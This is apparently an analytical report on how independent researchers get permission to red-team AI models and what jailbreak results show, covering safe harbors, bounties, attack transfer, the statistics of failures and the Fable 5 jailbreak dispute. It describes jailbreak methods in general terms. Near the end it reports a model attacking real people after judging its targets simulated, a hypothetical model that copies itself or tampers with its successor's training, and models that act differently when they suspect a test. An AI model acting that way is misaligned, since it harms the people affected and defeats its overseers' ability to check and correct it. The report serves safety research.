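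In return, researchers must test only the systems that the policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They must not disrupt the service, damage data or invade anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, researchers must stop testing, report the flaw and delete their copies of the data.

The legal part of the case rests on published policies that anyone can check. The evidence that these policies suppress research is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among the group and their colleagues. The group acknowledges that this sample leaves out people who were deterred from doing such research. That omission probably hides some of the effect, so readers can't tell from the paper how large the effect is.

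Company promises can also change. An older version of OpenAI's bug bounty rules offered safe harbor for research on "model issues", although it paid nothing for jailbreaks. Those rules took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements. OpenAI's general policies now forbid unsolicited safety testing, so researchers relying on the safe harbor should check whether it still applies.

### HackerOne's framework

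On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers whom third parties sue. These promises closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. They apply only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a business that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can't give permission on that developer's behalf.

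According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* documentation, companies must opt in to its safe harbor for AI research, while its older one for traditional security research is on by default for new programs. Adopting the AI safe harbor does not change a program's scope, so if a company lists only its website as open to testing, the safe harbor does not permit researchers to test its model. HackerOne also holds that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it may not withdraw protection afterwards.

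HackerOne puts a badge on the page of each program that adopts the framework, so researchers can check companies one at a time. CyberScoop and Help Net Security named no adopters in their launch coverage. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control of outside testing, and neither company answered its request for comment. OpenAI, for example, selects members of its red-teaming network through applications and commissions work from them, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year.

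A disclosure program can have a safe harbor and still exclude attacks on models. In May 2026, Anthropic's former program on HackerOne had the older safe harbor, but its entry for the AI version was blank, and its policy excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also reserved the sole right to judge good faith, as it had two years earlier when Longpre and colleagues criticised the practice. It then closed the program and moved reports to a new one, so these records do not show what applies now.

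The old policy also invited people to email Anthropic about jailbreaks, although it left red-teaming out of scope. A company can accept reports of flaws without permitting people to look for them, so researchers need to check that it does both.

### Why developers do not give blanket permission

The main reason is that people who want to misuse a model would claim to be researchers. A jailbreak written for a study can be identical to one written for a crime, and the company sees only the text. Anthropic faces a similar problem with cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. Penetration testers and criminals do many of the same things, so the difference lies in who is doing them and whether they are authorised. Anthropic therefore expects to block such high-risk requests until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

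Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbor would depend on people's conduct, not on what they call themselves. Anyone claiming protection would have to show afterward that they had followed the rules. A criminal who sold a jailbreak or used its output to hurt somebody would fail that test and could still face a lawsuit or prosecution. Longpre and colleagues add that current terms discourage honest researchers from investigating flaws that malicious users exploit anyway.

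This reply works well for the legal safe harbor, because a court can examine what a person did. It is less convincing for the technical one. If a company leaves an account open and its owner turns out to be dangerous, closing it later does not remove the information they already got from the model. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that universities, government bodies or non-profit groups approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has shared social media data with outside researchers in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. Advance approval keeps some of the delay and selection that independent researchers object to, but the company being tested no longer decides who gets access.

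Companies may also refuse researchers to protect themselves from the embarrassing headlines and lawsuits that independent research can produce. Longpre and colleagues fear that AI companies will restrict such research, as social media companies have. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), three of the group argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive led to a particular refusal. An independent appeal would help because the company would have to explain its decision to someone else.

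### Bug bounties and contests

Bug bounties and prize contests are the clearest way to get permission to attack a closed model. The permission covers only the targets, types of attack and conditions the organiser has set.

| Program | Target | What the organiser wants | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Its latest, most advanced model, with the classifiers then in use | Universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of biology questions | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
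| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack abilities | Reports go through HackerOne |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | OpenAI's products, especially agents | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | GPT-5.6 only, after a cut-off date | Failures of biology safeguards | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
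| Gray Swan's arena | Models that the organisers choose for each contest | Specific kinds of failure, listed in advance | Contest rules |

Anthropic gives members of its model safety program free access to a special version of the model, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. They may tell the public that the program exists and that they belong to it, but little else. They need Anthropic's express permission to disclose a jailbreak, even a resolved one, or to describe the classifiers or the model. Anthropic can keep and publish the data they submit. These terms suit someone who wants to earn money and help fix a flaw, but not an academic who needs to publish.

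Anthropic also invited attacks on classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly, through the bounty described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Permission of this kind lets researchers find flaws early, but outsiders cannot compare the results with what customers later receive.

OpenAI's public program, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), focuses more on agents than on chat. It covers, for example, attacks in which third-party text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI does not reward jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine. It handles some serious jailbreaks, such as those that yield dangerous biological information, through private campaigns that researchers must apply to join.

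The approved target can also change during a program. In its biology bounty, OpenAI set a date after which only GPT-5.6 would be in scope. Researchers from the earlier GPT-5.5 program did not need to reapply, but after that date, anyone comparing the two models' safeguards would have needed separate permission to test GPT-5.5.

Prize contests let many more people take part. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where members of the public compete to break models in set scenarios. In one 2025 contest, participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Contestants do not need to negotiate with each developer, and the organisers can publish comparisons across companies. But the organisers choose the models and define success, so a contestant with a different question has to find another way to study it.

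### How permission shapes the choice of target

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues observed that most independent red-teaming focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. They explained that Llama was popular because researchers could test it locally without risking an account. OpenAI's models were popular because they were capable, widely used and easy to reach through an API, and because the company often enforced its rules loosely. Biroli avoided frontier models partly because of their terms of service.

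Researchers may therefore be drawn to companies that tolerate attacks as much as to those that permit them in writing. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait to see what others get away with before they begin. A company that enforces its rules strictly may have fewer published flaws than a lenient competitor, even if its model is no safer. Uncertainty also affects which flaws researchers look for. Some may choose text over more provocative images, or mild failures over dangerous ones, because they expect less trouble.

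Official programs steer research towards the newest models and the harms that worry developers most, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Someone who wants to study political bias or medical advice for elderly users will find little in the table above. Access may also depend on personal connections. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's programs, and that less connected applicants may never get an answer.

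These arrangements most hinder studies that compare several companies' models. A team that wants to test four closed models may need four permissions, and one refusal leaves a gap in the comparison. A non-disclosure agreement with one company could also prevent the team from publishing that company's result beside the others. With open-weight models, the team could start work the same day.

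## What does an attack on one model show about other models?

Many researchers test an open-weight model and hope the result applies to closed models too. How much they can infer depends first on whether the attack worked. A successful jailbreak proves that the target had a flaw, at least in the version tested, through the access route used and on that date. A failed attempt proves much less, because the attack might succeed with better wording or on another try.

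### How much a failed attack proves

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts on a model and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. The statistical rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 3/*n* on the rate after *n* failures and no successes. At a 1% rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A model that withstood all 300 of the tester's attempts could therefore still be one that an attacker would probably break within 100.

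The rule of three assumes that the tries are independent, and a thousand rewordings of one bad idea are not. It also covers only the kind of attack that the tester used. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's persuasion attack on Fable 5 failed on all of the roughly 730 cybersecurity requests, which by the rule puts its success rate below about 0.4%. A second, adaptive attack, which revised its prompts in response to the model's replies, succeeded on four of the same requests. Across all topics, fixed disguises such as ciphers worked only 0.04% of the time on Fable 5, while the adaptive attack succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests, or 5.02%. Each adaptive attempt could involve many prompts, so these are not rates per prompt, but a team that had tried only the disguises would have underestimated the model's vulnerability.

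Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that outsiders in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three, usually applied to a number of tries, also works for hours if discoveries arrive at a steady rate. Finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 500 people of similar skill who each spent four hours on the model would find about six on average. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 hours of testing isn't enough to establish that.

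Anthropic said in its announcement of Fable 5 that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found one.

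In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's testers had broken every frontier system they tried, and that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. UKTN (2025) reported a similar rise of about 40-fold from the institute's own review. The 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break than its predecessors, but poor evidence that no such jailbreak exists, since the institute had broken every earlier system it tried. The 1,000 hours also can't be compared directly with the institute's hours, because its specialists may achieve in one hour what would take a typical bounty hunter many.

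Results also depend on how success is defined. Anthropic's announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were not there. FAR.AI's threshold of 75% of requests in one area of misuse is probably easier to meet. Under either definition, a model with no known universal jailbreak can have many narrow ones. The security platform 0DIN found that 11 jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. It described 11 as a minimum because its testing ended when Anthropic suspended the model three days after release.

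A failed attack is more informative when the same testers, with the same effort, have broken another model. That success serves as a positive control. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its July tests, reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under identical conditions. Those last two models may still have flaws, but the testers' lack of skill is unlikely to explain the result.

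### Measuring transfer

An attack transfers when researchers develop it on one model and it also works on another. The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of successful attacks on A that also work on B. To interpret this rate, a reader needs B's baseline, which is how often attacks of the same kind work on B, whether or not they work on A.

In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, 80 work on model A, 20 work on model B and 18 work on both. The transfer rate from B to A is 18 out of 20, or 90%, against a baseline of 80%. From A to B, it is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%, against a baseline of 20%. In both directions, knowing that an attack worked on one model raises its chance of working on the other by only an eighth. The large gap between 90% and 22.5% arises because A is weaker, and a large gap would appear even if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other.

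Researchers who choose a convenient target usually attack a weak model and want to learn about a strong one, but attacks tend to transfer at low rates in that direction.

Franco's results set an upper limit on this kind of transfer between two real models. The persuasion attack does not use the target's replies, so each model received prompts of the same kind on the same 7,826 requests. It succeeded on 235 requests with Opus 4.8 and on 33 with Fable 5. Even if all 33 were among the 235, no more than 14% of the successes on Opus 4.8 could have had a match on Fable 5, while every success on Fable 5 could have had one on Opus 4.8. Franco did not replay the successful prompts from one model on the other, so the actual overlap may be smaller.

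### Similar models tend to share weaknesses

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on why attacks transfer. It covers 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined 33 known jailbreaks with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, for about two million replies in all.

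For every pair of models, the team measured how well an input's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. Strength was the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the ten replies, and success meant that at least one reply scored above 0.5. The measure is the chance that an input that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

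They then measured how similar the two models' internal representations were. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others each model represented as closest to it. The more these lists overlapped, the more similar the models were considered to be. Because the prompts were harmless, the models' refusal training did not affect the measurement.

No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity does not make a model safe from another model's jailbreaks. Similarity and transfer were more strongly correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The team also made one model more like another by training it on the second model's replies to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks then transferred better. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because it suggests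 that similarity helps cause transfer.

The study provides less evidence on whether attacks transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A. Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs by treating the two directions separately, but their main measure averages them, which leaves 190 distinct results. Their similarity measure also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't calculate it for closed commercial models, where a forecast of transfer would be most useful.

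### Some closed models resist transferred attacks

To test whether attacks transfer to closed models, researchers have to replay them and count how many succeed. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used 50 harmful requests to develop attacks on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. They then sent the 40 attacks that had produced the most harmful replies, unchanged, to five closed models. They counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm.

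| Closed model | Successes out of 40 | Transfer rate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% | 9% to 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |

Forty attacks are too few to distinguish the two Claude models from each other, but the gap between them and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash is too large to be due to chance. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues interpret this gap as a difference between companies, which is plausible, but one or two models per company is little evidence for it. Similarity between the source and target models could also explain part of the pattern, since OpenAI made the source model and two of the targets, but it would not explain why Gemini did as badly as GPT-5.

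These rates are probably higher than a typical jailbreak would achieve, because the team replayed only its strongest attacks, and Angell and colleagues found that stronger attacks transfer more often. The team also replayed the attacks against commercial services, which may run their own filters, so the low rates for Claude could reflect the model's training, the service's filters or both.

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a much broader test, with 46 models from 13 families, but they developed all the attacks for the transfer part on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This design can compare targets, but it can't show whether attacks developed on a different source model would rank them differently. Angell's results suggest they might, because each target resembles some source models more than others.

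A team that finds an attack on an open model should describe it as a flaw in that model and a reason to test others. Trying the same attack on a closed model takes little effort, though the team may need permission. If the attack transfers, the developers of all the affected models need to know.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Franco in effect tested whether models from one developer share weaknesses by attacking three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, which cover ten categories from privacy to child safety. Each model faced every request under two kinds of attack, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. The first was persuasion, which reframes a request once, and the second was an adaptive search, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed.

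| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed jailbreaks | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
| Success rate, with rough 95% margin | 5.76% ± 0.37 | 2.72% ± 0.25 | 8.19% ± 0.43 |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
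| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The margins come from the standard formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is 15,652. They are slightly too narrow because each request appears twice, once for each attack. If the second attempt at a request added no information, the margins would grow by a factor of √2, to 0.52, 0.36 and 0.61 points. The three ranges would still not overlap, so the differences on these requests are unlikely to be due to chance.

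A different mix of requests could still change the ranking, because attack success varies by topic. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation and about 1% of those involving privacy. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, while both Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5 was the strongest overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A tester who had studied only Opus 4.8 would have warned users of the Fable models about phishing and ransomware instead of the topics where those models are weaker.

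#### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because Franco tested them together, using the same attacking model. Attacks succeeded less than half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. But 44% of the attempts on Fable 5 got an empty reply, which cannot count as harmful. Among the attempts that the models answered, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often on both, and Fable 5 was clearly more resistant only to persuasion.

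Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to the search is a greater tendency to decline. But the empty replies may have come from Anthropic's classifiers instead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's API blocks requests to Fable 5 that the classifiers flag, unless the developer turns on the fallback to an older model. If that happened here, some of the resistance that the study attributes to the model came from the classifiers. Looking only at answered attempts does not fully fix this, since Fable 5 and the classifiers may have stopped the most dangerous prompts and left an easier set.

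All the requests went through the same hosted gateway, which kept the access route constant but made it harder to tell how each request was handled. An empty reply could be a refusal, a block by a classifier or a technical fault. If the gateway had used the fallback, some replies recorded as Fable 5's would have come from Opus 4.8. This seems to have been uncommon, because the search succeeded on 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.6% with Fable 5, and frequent fallback should have brought the two figures closer together. This evidence is indirect, and a breakdown of the empty replies by cause would be more conclusive.

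#### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The comparison with Fable 5.1 is weaker because it used a newer attacking model. Franco gives three reasons to think the newer attacker does not explain the whole increase. First, the two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same family. Second, a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, but the search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Third, a stronger attacker should help both kinds of attack about equally, but the success rate rose about 18-fold under persuasion and less than twofold under the search.

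The second reason is the best of the three because it shows that something about the target changed. The third is less secure. Franco states that the gap between the two Fable models under the search was "exactly zero" among answered attempts, but the study reports rates of 9.74% and 12.07%. A modestly stronger attacker could account for a gap of that size. Persuasion also depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, so a better writer might gain more there than in a search that allows revision, though it would have to be a much better writer to raise the rate from 0.42% to 7.63%.

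Franco also used a different AI scorer for Fable 5.1, which may have had the opposite effect. During the search, the scorer picks out replies that look harmful, and the five judges see only those. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the flagged replies for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer seems to have been more selective, so it may have missed more real jailbreaks. Franco reasonably considers the direction of the change between the two models defensible but its size uncertain.

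#### The choice of judges

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 has the highest success rate when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does when three or more are required. Fable 5 has the lowest at every threshold. The absolute rates are even more sensitive to the judging. The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges, one of which approved nearly everything that reached it, and reported that the search succeeded on Opus 4.8 about 11% of the time. With the later panel of five, the rate was 8.52%.

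No human has checked the judgments on a large scale. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with something like a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. A judge reading only the opening lines would have marked these attacks as failures.

Fable 5.1 directly succeeded Fable 5, yet a good result for Fable 5 would have been a poor guide to Fable 5.1, especially on persuasion. An organisation that upgrades should therefore repeat its tests, even for a minor version change.

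### Open and closed models on the same cyber requests

The data company Scale compared open and closed models without developing attacks on either. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September test in which six models received 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge recorded a violation when a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

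An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44% of the prompts, or about 810 replies. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or fewer than 19 replies. With this many prompts, the sampling error on the 44% is only about two percentage points.

The results support a general warning against using an open-weight model to estimate how a closed one will behave. Davies likewise reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. But the 44% is the worst model's rate in Scale's test, not an average for open-weight models. The closed models also differed greatly, so knowing that a model is closed does not tell a tester whether to expect violations on one prompt in ten or one in a thousand. Knowing that it is capable helps little either, because capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation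 in jailbreak resistance in the institute's tests.

Each of Scale's prompts was a single message. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because attackers use them that way, and the ranking might change under such a test. A violation also does not show how much an attacker gained, since a weaker model may readily answer a request but do it badly. Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favour closed models over open ones.

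Scale uses the gap to argue against excessive caution. If a frontier model refuses to explain a common security tool, defenders lose help and attackers turn to a more permissive model. That argument works only when the permissive model has the same knowledge or ability.

### Testing a model and testing a product

Open-weight and closed targets also differ in the safeguards around the model. Attacking downloaded weights shows whether the model's training makes it refuse, so it is the better choice for studying how well a training method holds up. Attacking a commercial service shows whether a user can get harmful material past all of the company's safeguards, so it is the better choice for studying the risk to the public.

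A model can be much easier to jailbreak without its classifiers than with them. In an Anthropic experiment, adding classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% figure would badly overstate the risk from the guarded service, and the 4.4% figure would badly understate the risk if someone stole the weights and ran the model without classifiers. Measuring the two layers separately and multiplying the results would also be wrong, because wording that persuades a model to cooperate may make a request easier or harder for a classifier to spot.

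Ordinary performance tests have the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a benchmark on which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards handed to it. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that Opus 4.8 received about 15% of the tasks. The combined score describes what customers get, and the article points out that a score without the classifiers would describe a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use.

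#### The dispute over Pliny's jailbreak

A public argument in June 2026 was about this distinction. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what they said were the model's hidden instructions.

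Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The company's main protection against the most serious dangers is a set of classifiers separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them. Anthropic added that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

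The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had got around the model's restriction on helping with cyberattacks within days. But according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of security practitioners argued in an open letter that the reported bypasses did not make Fable 5 a unique threat, because other models could produce the same results.

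Pliny and Anthropic could both be right about part of this. An input that gets Fable 5 to give an answer its training should have prevented is a jailbreak of the model in the ordinary sense, but not necessarily of the classifiers, which Anthropic designed to cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers were not designed to cover psychological manipulation, so the safeguards there are mainly the model's own training and whatever monitoring the company does. Three weeks later, Anthropic used milder language, calling the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to then "minor", meaning that they had got past the safeguards only where the blocked requests were unlikely to be dangerous.

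The hidden instructions add little to Pliny's case. Anthropic publishes such instructions itself and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them.

The published evidence does not settle the factual dispute. Pliny chose which screenshots to post, and they don't show how often the attacks succeeded. Anthropic can see which model wrote each reply, but outsiders can't check its account, and the company had an obvious interest in defending a model it had just released. For a convincing test, researchers would use a fixed list of requests in the areas the classifiers cover, save every fallback notice, and have experts compare the answers with what a search engine or a weaker model provides.

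## What can tests of public models show about models that are not public?

By late 2026 the leading developers had stronger models than any they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to make safe enough to release. Anonymous sources can exaggerate, but there is also public evidence of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

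Companies release some of the strongest models only to approved organisations and keep others internal. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has described an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Its staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, so keeping a model internal does not necessarily mean the company judged it too dangerous to sell.

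The gap between public and internal models may widen. Mills reports a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. If they did, outsiders testing public models would fall further and further behind the frontier.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the easiest pair to compare because they share one underlying model, though different safeguards make that model at least three separate targets. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic gave its cyberdefence partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place.

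Anthropic says that its public model, Fable 5, performs effectively the same as the restricted Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions that involve no fallback. But on a set of offensive cyber tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, while Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable 5's score on those tasks measures how reliably the classifiers step in, so it isn't evidence that the model can't hack. It also doesn't show how well the classifiers work against someone trying to evade them, because Anthropic's test included no such attempts.

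Tests of a public model can also miss what a non-public model can do in biology. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. This is a step in designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Without task-specific training, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. A member of the public could not have found this out by testing Fable 5, which passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

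A successful jailbreak of the public version may not reveal the full capability of the non-public one. Amazon's researchers found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic reported that several weaker models could identify the same ones. The jailbreak exposed a gap in the safeguards but provided almost no evidence about the limits of Mythos 5's capabilities.

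Even so, testing Fable 5's safeguards is probably the most useful thing an outsider can do about Mythos 5. An attacker with a universal jailbreak for the cyber classifiers would have roughly the same access as Anthropic's approved partners, without needing approval. The restriction on Mythos 5 is therefore only as strong as the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic's evidence for those safeguards includes a test by an outside partner in which Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner added one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that the safeguards resist casual misuse, but weaker evidence that they resist skilled attackers, who can revise their prompts over many turns, as Franco's adaptive search did.

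### What carries over to a hidden model

A public test can show the minimum that a restricted version of the same model can do. If Fable 5 completes a task, Mythos 5 can almost certainly complete it too, but we can't conclude anything about Mythos 5 when a classifier stops Fable 5. The minimum is less reliable for a separate internal model such as Model 2, since an exploratory version may be better overall but worse at particular tasks.

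| Result on Fable 5 | What it suggests about Mythos 5 | What it suggests about a separate internal model |
|---|---|---|
| It completes a difficult task | Mythos 5 can do it too | The model can probably do it, if it is stronger overall |
| It makes no progress because a classifier steps in | Nothing about ability | Nothing about ability |
| A jailbreak overcomes the model's own refusals | The jailbreak will probably work | A reason to test, especially if the models are closely related |
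| A jailbreak gets past a classifier | The flaw matters only where Mythos 5 still has that classifier | Little, unless the company uses the same classifier there |
| It misleads users during ordinary work | Mythos 5 probably does so about as often | A reason to test; the rate could be higher or lower |

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in the opposite direction. It measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, in Mythos 5 and reasonably inferred that the level in Fable 5 would be similar because both products use the same model weights.

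Assuming that a public model's results apply to an internal one is much less reasonable when the two are different models. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal representations, so a close relative of a public model may well share its weaknesses. But success rates can change a great deal from one version to the next, as they did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 when Franco tested persuasion. A kind of failure found in a public model is worth looking for in an internal one, but the attack success rate on the public model is a poor estimate of the rate on the internal model.

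Some risks depend on how a company uses a model, and no test of a public product can detect them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tampers with its successor's training. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that even outside testing of a finished model just before release comes too late. Its main example is the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills attributes the hack to unreleased models, and Apollo traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development than outside testers usually see.

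Any test is also weaker evidence about real use because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use, but suspicion alone doesn't show that this is happening. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

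In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK government test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

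### Who tests models before release

Government institutes and invited evaluators do most of the outside testing of models that the public can't use. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. After the dispute that led to the June export controls, Anthropic promised to expand government partners' early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the evaluators and provide computing power for their tests.

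These commitments leave two gaps. The partners are to test models "before broad release", so it is unclear whether or when they would test a model like Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. The commitments also include no promise to publish the results. When CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A government body's verdict is some evidence, but readers can't tell from that phrase which attacks CAISI tried, for how long, or how many succeeded.

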